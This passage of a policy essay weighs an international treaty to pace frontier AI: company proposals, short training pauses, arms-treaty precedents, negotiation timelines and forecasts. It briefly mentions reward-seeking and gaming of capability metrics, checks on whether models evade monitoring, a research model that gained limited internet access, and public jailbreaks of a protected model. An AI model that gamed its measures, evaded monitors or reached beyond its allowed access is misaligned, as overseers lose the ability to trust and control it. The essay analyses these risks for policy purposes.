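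These rates also describe a world without a treaty. Costs fall partly because companies keep training new and more efficient models, and a cap could stop that training. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models able to run on a home computer's graphics chip trailed the frontier by a year or less. Those models mostly come from companies with big clusters, so fewer new ones would appear under a treaty. But no treaty could recall models people had already downloaded, and engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run them. If a dangerous ability already existed when the treaty began, counting data centres might contain it for only a few years.

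### What the companies have proposed

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development, because the world lacks them, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

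Amodei went further that September. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he proposed that outside evaluators work permanently inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to unchecked progress, and that their governments then seek a global arrangement. He thought an extra year or two spent making models safer could greatly reduce the risk.

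In late November Amodei asked Congress for a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a developer could use a new frontier model to help build its successor. How the wait would interact with automation matters more than its length. If each generation of models now takes six months to build, a 90-day wait would stretch that to nine months at most. If automation cut the build time to one month, the same wait would make each generation take four months. The rule would slow progress most when progress was fastest, which is presumably why Amodei compares it to a control rod in a reactor. It would never stop progress, and he doesn't want it to. In Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), he calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". Rep. Casar replied that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

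OpenAI proposed limits on ability. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for evolving limits on how far AI exceeds people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. They suggest measuring ability mainly by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text it hasn't seen. OpenAI reports its logarithm, also called the loss:

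loss = −average of ln(p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A loss of 0.91, roughly GPT-4's, means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that its models began producing groundbreaking mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 (47%). He expects further unforeseen abilities at around 0.7 (50%) and wants developers to agree not to cross a limit until they can monitor models better.

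In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the data but doubts that loss can serve as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns to solve problems by trial and error. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss (0.904 and 0.902), but IT之家 reports that they scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's version of a general ability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss of 0.876 but scored only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warns that developers could game the measure, or do more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to aim for a high score.

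Pachocki had conceded part of this, including that loss doesn't measure what models gain from reasoning step by step. Kaplan prefers a combination of ability tests, checks on whether models can evade monitoring, embedded auditors and a delay before a company uses a new model itself. This would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder for two governments that distrust each other to agree on. OpenAI's plan also lacks an agreed milestone and anyone to verify it, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026).

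### Pauses of a few weeks

Companies have also stopped some work. In August 2026 OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. From 20 September to 1 October it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Altman and Brockman write that the September pause came at a "real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and may delay it further, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). Anthropic also waits 14 days before letting each new frontier model help improve its successors.

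These pauses are evidence that a leading developer can stop a large project and restart it, and will sometimes accept the financial cost. They provide little evidence about a halt lasting years. During an 11-day pause, a company keeps its staff, customers and competitive position, and idle equipment costs it little. If 100,000 chips at $30,000 each wear out over five years, leaving them unused costs about $18 million for 11 days and $3 billion for all five years, though the company could recover some of that by using the chips to serve customers. Over several years, researchers would leave and investors would demand their money back or a new plan.

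Outsiders also can't easily check a company's account of its delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date and that its products kept arriving in the meantime. It also notes that Anthropic disclosed the delay in a filing to investors, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the company probably did postpone something. A rival government would want better evidence than an investor filing.

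### The case against slowing down

The strongest moral objection is that delay costs lives. About 60 million people die every year. Suppose that advanced AI would prevent ten million of those deaths. A two-year delay would then cost 20 million lives. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would save more lives than it cost only if it lowered the chance of everybody dying by more than

20 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 0.24 percentage points

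Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10%, and thinks a two-year delay for safety research would cut it to 8%, should support the delay. Anyone who thinks the risk is near zero, or that the extra time wouldn't reduce it, should oppose the delay. Counting future generations makes the case for delay much stronger.

Delay would also reduce economic growth. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year, so losing one percentage point of growth would mean losing over $1 trillion in the first year, and the loss compounds. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Stanford economist Charles Jones weighed faster growth against the risk of extinction. He found that how much risk people should accept depends heavily on how much they value extra income once they are well off. If that value falls quickly, they should accept very little risk for faster growth, but a good deal more if AI would also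 help them live longer.

Supporters of a slowdown reply that people could keep using existing models and developing AI for specific purposes such as drug discovery. This reduces the loss but doesn't remove it, since the models people can't train might have been much better at science.

The usual political objection to a slowdown is that rivals would gain. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over rivals. But ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that China's progress depends partly on American progress. Chinese developers train on the outputs of American models, buy data more cheaply once it is a few months old, and copy methods that others have tested. They are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind without this help. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to draw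 on.

These estimates rest on little evidence about how much copying helps. They also support a slowdown of months far better than one of years. If American developers made no progress for five years, Chinese developers would pass them even with nobody to copy. Widening the lead first may not help, because no lead may ever seem wide enough. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead would be enough and getting no clear answer.

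A treaty that bound China would deal with open competition, but a cheater would gain more the longer the others held back. A hidden training run that needed three years could finish during a ten-year slowdown but not a two-year one. A longer project would also give spies more chances to find it. If, for illustration, they had a 30% chance of finding it each year, it would have about a one-in-three chance of staying secret for three years.

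Critics add that a pause may only postpone progress. Chips and ideas would accumulate while training was on hold, and developers could make a large and dangerous leap when the limits ended. This seems a good argument against ending a slowdown all at once, but it is weaker against raising the cap gradually, with tests at each level.

Finally, a slowdown may protect the companies that are already ahead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video start-up, who thinks Amodei's rules would let established companies write the terms and shut out everyone else. Anthropic had sold its shares to the public 11 days before Amodei published his essay. A ban on new training could help the owner of the best existing model, since nobody could legally train a better one. But companies that were behind could still catch up with the leader until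 they reached the cap, which would reduce its ability to charge high prices. Anthropic also warned investors that safety measures could cost it revenue. The danger to competition seems real enough that a regulator should set the rules and a court should be able to review them, but it isn't a reason to think the companies invented the risk from AI.

### When people have held back a technology

Supporters of a treaty often point to technologies that people chose not to use. In most of these cases, restraint was cheap.

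In 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Dozens of countries then banned the cloning of people. Nobody has credibly reported a cloned baby since, although Chinese scientists had cloned monkeys by 2018. But few parents wanted a clone, and the method was dangerous. Dolly was the only live lamb from 277 attempts.

Scientists have also mostly refrained from germline editing, which changes genes that children pass on. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, announced that he had edited the genes of twin girls. Other scientists condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Most families lose little from this restraint, because parents who carry a serious genetic disease can usually have doctors test their embryos instead. Even so, interest has returned, and in 2025 an American start-up, Preventive,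 raised about $30 million to research embryo editing.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spreading reflective particles high in the atmosphere. A single rich country could probably afford it, but none has tried. A Harvard team called off a small balloon test in Sweden in 2021, after Saami and environmental groups objected, and ended the project in 2024. Holding back may lead to many more heatwaves and crop failures, though the risks of going ahead are also poorly known. But the cooling would spread across borders, so a country that waits doesn't fall behind one that acts, whereas AI developers and governments expect to fall behind if they slow down and others don't.

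Nuclear power is the best example of costly restraint. Italians voted against it in 1987, a year after the Chernobyl accident, and Italy soon closed its last reactors. Germany sped up its exit after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed its last three reactors in April 2023. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha, 2022) estimated that replacing nuclear power, mostly with coal, cost €3 billion to €8 billion a year, largely through deaths from air pollution. Voters accepted these costs for over a decade. But Germany could buy electricity from its neighbours, and it lost no military advantage by closing reactors. Restraint has weakened elsewhere, with Belgium repealing its own phase-out law in 2025.

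A few states have given up weapons they considered valuable. Sweden abandoned a serious nuclear weapons programme in the 1960s, when it expected American help in a war with the Soviet Union. South Africa dismantled six finished bombs around 1990, after the main military threat it faced had faded. These cases are closer to AI because they involved security, but neither country was giving up a lead over a great rival.

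### Three arms treaties that ended

The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, did limit weapons that mattered to their rivalry. Three of those treaties have since ended.

| Treaty | What it limited | In force | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile | Defences against long-range missiles | 1972–2002 | The United States withdrew |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500–5,500 km | 1988–2019 | The United States withdrew, accusing Russia of cheating |
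| New START | Long-range nuclear weapons, including 1,550 deployed warheads each | 2011–2026 | Russia suspended its part in 2023, and the treaty expired |

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required its signatories to give up little at first because missile defences barely worked. The United States shut its only permitted site within months of opening it in 1975. By 2001 the technology looked better and President Bush wanted protection against smaller states, so staying in the treaty meant giving up more. An AI slowdown would require countries to give up a great deal from the start.

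China, which never joined the 1987 missile treaty, put pressure on it by building a large force of the missiles that the United States and Russia had given up. The United States left on the formal grounds that Russia had broken the treaty, an accusation American officials first made publicly in 2014, but many of them also wanted such missiles in Asia. A third country that approached the frontier of AI would put similar pressure on an agreement between the United States and China.

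New START wasn't especially burdensome for the United States or Russia, but it depended on a relationship that collapsed when Russia invaded Ukraine. Its text also allowed only one extension of up to five years, which Presidents Biden and Putin used in 2021. After that, keeping its limits binding meant negotiating a new treaty and getting it through the Senate.

Still, the first two treaties lasted about thirty years each. An AI treaty that lasted half as long would give researchers far more time than the year or two Amodei hoped for.

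### When to lift the limits

A government is more likely to accept a limit if it knows what would end it. Lennart Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* examines such exit conditions in eight arms and environmental treaties. None of the treaties specifies what would show that its purpose had been achieved. Their exit conditions mostly cover how a state can leave early. Several let a party withdraw, after some months' notice, if "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests.

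Finke separates conditions that end an agreement from conditions that only relax it, and prefers raising the training cap in steps. He judges a condition by four criteria. It should reflect the true level of risk, even when companies try to game it. Everyone should be able to tell whether it has been met. It should leave governments enough freedom that they don't feel forced to cheat, and it should have worked in earlier treaties. He puts accuracy first and precedent last. His grades for the main candidates are:

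| Condition | Accuracy | Ease of checking | National freedom | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI incidents for a period | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
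| A new body writes the conditions later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

Progress in safety gets the best grade for accuracy, but there is no agreed way to measure it. In Finke's example of a misleading test, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model give harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also distort an incident record by deliberately causing an incident.

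Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering uncontrolled AI, catastrophic misuse and wider harm to society. If the parties couldn't agree on them, they could extend the limits for two years or let the agreement end. A state could leave early with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre.

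That recommendation has a serious weakness. If the agreement ends unless everyone renews it, a government that wants to race again only has to refuse every proposed condition and wait. Four months' notice is also short when the departing state already has its data centres, because it could prepare a training run during the notice period and start it on the last day.

The parties could reverse the default, so that the cap stayed until the United States and China both agreed to raise it. But then either country could prolong a freeze that suited it, and the other would worry about this before signing. As a compromise, the cap might rise slightly each year unless the organisation's scientists, including members from both countries, reported that a specific safety test had failed. Both governments would know roughly what to expect, and neither could end the limits or freeze them for ever just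 by refusing to vote.

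## Adding up the years

Even a treaty with good limits and a sensible exit condition would be worthless if it took effect after somebody had built the AI it was supposed to prevent. The nine treaties in the table, which people cite as precedents, give a rough idea of how long governments need.

| Treaty | Danger recognised | Talks began | Opened for signature | In force | Both leading powers bound |
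|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial test ban | 1954 | 1958 | 1963 | 1963 | 1963 |
| Non-Proliferation | 1946 | 1965 | 1968 | 1970 | 1970 |
| Biological weapons | 1925 | 1969 | 1972 | 1975 | 1975 |
| Chemical weapons | 1925 | 1984 | 1993 | 1997 | 1997 |
| Intermediate-range missiles | 1977 | 1981 | 1987 | 1988 | 1988 |
| Ozone (Montreal) | 1974 | 1982 | 1987 | 1989 | 1989 |
| Climate (Kyoto) | 1988 | 1991 | 1998 | 2005 | Never |
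| Landmines | 1992 | 1996 | 1997 | 1999 | Never |
| Comprehensive test ban | 1954 | 1994 | 1996 | Not yet | Not yet |

The dates for recognising the danger are the most debatable. Governments first argued over atomic weapons at the UN in 1946. In 1925 they banned the use of gas and germs in war, but not their possession. In 1977 the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, warned about the imbalance of weapons in Europe. The ozone and climate talks count from the start of work on the convention that preceded each protocol. The chemical talks count from 1984, the date used in *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025), although governments had a draft to discuss from 1968. The leading powers are the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia), except for ozone (the United States and the European Community) and climate (the United States and China).

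| Interval | Median | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Danger recognised to start of talks | 8 years | 3 to 59 years |
| Start of talks to signature | 5 years | 1 to 9 years |
| Signature to entry into force | 2 years | Under a year to more than 30 |
| Start of talks to both leading powers bound | 7 years | 5 years to never |

In the medians, an unfinished step counts as longer than any finished one. In six of the nine cases, governments took longer to start talking than to agree on a text.

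For AI, the Bletchley Declaration of 2023 reasonably marks recognition, but the United States and China haven't begun negotiating limits. If they started in 2027, a treaty would bind both in 2034 at the median pace, or in 2032 at the fastest pace in the table.

### The treaties that never happened

Those figures are too optimistic, because people looking for precedents pick treaties that exist. Governments have also held talks on international control of atomic energy, on autonomous weapons, on cyberattacks by states and on ending the production of uranium and plutonium for bombs. None of these talks has produced a binding limit on the leading powers. With these four added, seven of the thirteen cases never bound both leading powers, so the median wait is no longer a finite number of years.

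Statistical studies have the same problem. Bennett chose ten arms treaties partly based on how many states had ratified them and how well those states had complied. Official negotiations for the ten took a median of about two years, but for most of them governments had done preparatory work for much longer.

In *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain*, Korula (1992) studied 61 environmental treaties and found that European states took 4.2 years on average to accept one. Korula also cites an earlier study of 33 agreements that found an average of 5.8 years. Both samples include only treaties that had taken effect, so Korula had to leave out the 1982 Law of the Sea Convention, which did not take effect until 1994. The communist and formerly communist states of Eastern Europe took 4.1 years, compared with 4.3 for the European Community, a difference that was not statistically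 significant. Korula suggests that rival interests within their bureaucracies slowed the Eastern European states down. This is weak evidence against expecting China to ratify quickly because its parliament obeys the Party.

*Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?* (2012) examined 88 regional trade agreements, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate, and found that talks lasted longer when more countries took part. In *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*, Simonelli (2011) studied 168 agreements and found that security talks ran longer when an intergovernmental organisation made the first proposal. Both results favour starting with talks between the United States and China rather than at the United Nations.

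### What made some treaties quick

Only three parties negotiated the partial test ban, and they left out underground tests when including them proved too hard. Each side could already detect the other's tests in the atmosphere without sending inspectors. New START took about a year to negotiate because it replaced a treaty whose inspection system had run for 15 years. The landmine treaty had many parties but a narrow aim, and its campaigners let the reluctant powers stay out.

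Negotiations with few parties can still take years. The talks on intermediate-range missiles involved only two governments, but the Soviet delegation walked out in November 1983 and talks didn't resume until March 1985. They finished after Gorbachev came to power and changed what the Soviet Union would accept.

Bennett, who interviewed 21 negotiators and other experts, concludes that a verification system makes a treaty harder to finish but more effective if negotiators succeed. He links failure most strongly with technology that has both civilian and military uses. An AI treaty would need a new verification system for that kind of technology. It could have few parties and a narrow aim, but the two governments would start with much less experience with verification than the negotiators of New START had.

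### Whether an accident would help

Shocks have sometimes made governments act fast. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet government announced it only two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the fallout. That September governments adopted a convention requiring states to give early notice of a nuclear accident that could affect other countries. It took effect in October, six months after the explosion.

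The Security Council can act faster still. Seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it ordered every state to make the financing of terrorism a crime. The order was binding immediately, without ratification. If an AI accident frightened all five permanent members, the council could in principle order a temporary halt to large training runs in the same way.

Other shocks have produced much less. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed a binding duty to upgrade existing reactors, but in 2015 governments settled for a declaration. In June 2017 NotPetya, a destructive program that the American and British governments later blamed on the Russian military, did an estimated $10 billion of damage. UN talks on rules for cyberattacks had just deadlocked. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* points out that those talks began in 2004 and by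 2015 had produced 11 norms, all of which are still voluntary. Hiroshima didn't lead to international control of the bomb, and Covid-19 has so far led to an agreement that isn't in force.

The fast responses required little that the major powers opposed. The Chernobyl convention required governments to report accidents but did not limit how they built reactors. Its drafters also had a head start because the International Atomic Energy Agency had published guidelines on the subject the year before. Based on cases like this, Bennett's main advice is that governments should do the technical and legal work early, so that a text is ready when agreement becomes politically possible.

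An AI accident would therefore be more likely to strengthen the incident channel between the United States and China than to produce a cap on training. A cap would probably need an accident that made both governments afraid of their own AI as well as each other's. If a Chinese system caused the damage, American leaders might conclude that Chinese developers were careless and see a chance to get further ahead. Nobody can plan on an accident that changes policy and still leaves the world able to recover.

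### How much time forecasters expect

Several prominent forecasters now expect very advanced AI well before 2032. In the AI Futures Project's November *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They mean AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

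Their main new evidence came from METR, a group that evaluates AI models, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR guessed that AI caused roughly 80% of the acceleration.

Others are nearly as bullish:

- **Sentinel**, a forecasting group, moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*.
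- **Demis Hassabis**, who runs Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with the full range of human mental abilities, in 2028 or 2029. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that in December 2025 he had put it five to ten years away.
- **Shane Legg**, another DeepMind founder, raised his odds of "minimal AGI" before 2028 from 50% to 65% in November, as Inc. Russia reports. This is a lower bar, meaning AI that can do the mental tasks most people typically do. Legg has put full AGI three to six years later, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*.

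These dates change a lot. *AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project's 2025 scenario, put the breakthrough in 2027. In February 2026 the project delayed its AGI forecast to between 2029 and 2032, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026), but by November it again expected the main events in 2027. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with moving the forecast earlier but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

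Some expect much slower progress. Marcus says in *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis* that there will be no AGI this decade. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the fast forecasts rely on tidy benchmark tasks, while data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work. From June to October, the length of the real tasks that OpenAI's models could finish 80% of the time grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* implied.

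Naam uses little evidence from Anthropic, whose speed changed the other forecasters' minds, so the two sides are partly describing different companies. The recent record is also evidence against assuming slow progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked forecasts against 18 months of progress. Experts had underestimated it, and forecasters with the best record in geopolitics had done worse than the experts. Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

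If the November forecasts are right, even the fastest treaty would come about five years after AI took over AI research. A treaty begun in 2027 might be in time, though, if Marcus is right.

Forecasts of the treaty itself are much scarcer. Lifland and colleagues want the whole industry to pause and governments then to reach an agreement, but they give no odds of either. A prediction market would struggle with the question because traders would have to agree on whether an incident channel or an unratified text counted as a treaty, and their money would be tied up for years. Anyone who expected a superintelligence to kill everybody would also have little reason to bet, because they wouldn't expect to be alive to collect.

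### Multiplying the steps

A common way to estimate the odds is to multiply the chances of each step. Suppose a treaty needs voters, a national law, a bargain with China, limits that inspectors can check, ratification, and governments that keep to it for years. If each of the six steps has a 70% chance and they are independent, the chance of completing them all is

0.7⁶ ≈ 12%

But the steps affect each other. Passing a strict law at home would make a treaty easier for a government to ratify, and testing inspections with its rival first would make a bargain less risky. The table shows how much this matters.

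| Assumption | Chance that every step succeeds |
|---|---|
| Six independent steps at 70% | 12% |
| Eight independent steps at 70% | 6% |
| First of six at 70%, each later one at 80% if the last succeeded | 23% |
| First of six at 70%, each later one at 90% if the last succeeded | 41% |
| First of six at 70%, each later one at 60% if the last succeeded | 5% |

The last row is also possible. A concession that won over Beijing could lose votes in the Senate, and tough inspections might satisfy the Senate but not Beijing.

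A shared cause can raise the chance of completing every step, just as steps that help each other can. For example, there might be a 50% chance that leaders in both countries become seriously afraid of superintelligence. If they do, each step has a 95% chance of success, and if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of completing all six is now 37%, about three times the 12% we would get by treating the steps as independent. Nearly all of that 37% comes from the case in which leaders are afraid.

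In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump about a 50% chance at each and arrived at 2%. Trump won the nomination, and although one surprise doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, a candidate who survives the first few stages has usually shown strengths that help in the later ones.

The number of steps is also partly arbitrary, as the first two rows of the table show. Someone who wants a low answer can split one step into three and give each new one a generous-looking 70%. The calculation assumes that every step is necessary, though a president might get around the Senate with an executive agreement, or a crisis might make an election campaign unnecessary. Multiplication is still useful for finding the weakest step. If five steps each had a 90% chance and the bargain with China had 20%, the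 total would again be 12%, and the bargain would offer the most room to raise it.

### Ways to save time

**Staged agreements** could begin before a full treaty is ready, with duties that both governments can already carry out, such as counting chips or reporting incidents, and add limits later. The Indian Express article favours this layered approach, with nuclear-style inspection only for the most capable systems. The risk is that governments stop after the easy part. They banned most nuclear tests in 1963 but didn't open a treaty against the rest for signature until 1996, and the cyber norms have never become binding. A first AI agreement would reduce this risk if it set a deadline for negotiating the next one, though that wouldn't force the parties to agree.

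Interim deals between leaders can be much faster than treaties. On 27 September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons from service. Soviet President Mikhail Gorbachev replied with similar measures eight days later. The two countries took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty. An American and a Chinese president could likewise announce a six-month halt to the largest AI training runs.

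The 1991 promises had no inspections, however, and American officials later said that Russia hadn't kept all of them. Both sides were also giving up weapons they no longer much wanted, as the Cold War was ending. Frontier AI is what both governments want most, so a halt without inspections probably wouldn't last long. It could still give negotiators a few months in which the problem wasn't getting worse.

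**Work on verification** can begin before any talks. In 1976 the disarmament conference in Geneva set up a group of seismologists, who spent years working out how to detect underground nuclear tests and held a worldwide trial in 1984. When negotiations on a comprehensive test ban began ten years later, much of the technical work was already done, and the negotiators finished in under three years. American and Chinese engineers could start testing ways to check data centres now. But the US Senate didn't ratify the test ban, even with good seismology available. Illegal training runs also become easier to hide each year as better algorithms reduce the computing power they need, which was not true of nuclear explosions.

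Finally, **national limits** could give diplomats more time to negotiate. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, someone in a third country would probably catch up in a couple of years. A long American pause could use up the lead that gives Washington something to bargain with, but a short one with a fixed end might show Beijing that the offer of mutual limits was serious.

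If AI could take over AI research by the end of 2027, these estimates suggest that a halt by the two countries would delay that until about the end of 2029, still more than two years before the earliest a treaty could arrive at the pace of past ones. If Hassabis's later date of 2029 is right, the halt would last until 2031 and the gap would shrink to about a year. Strict control of chip exports to third countries could extend the halt further. But the halt would have to start before the dangerous system existed, and the two governments haven't yet begun to negotiate one.
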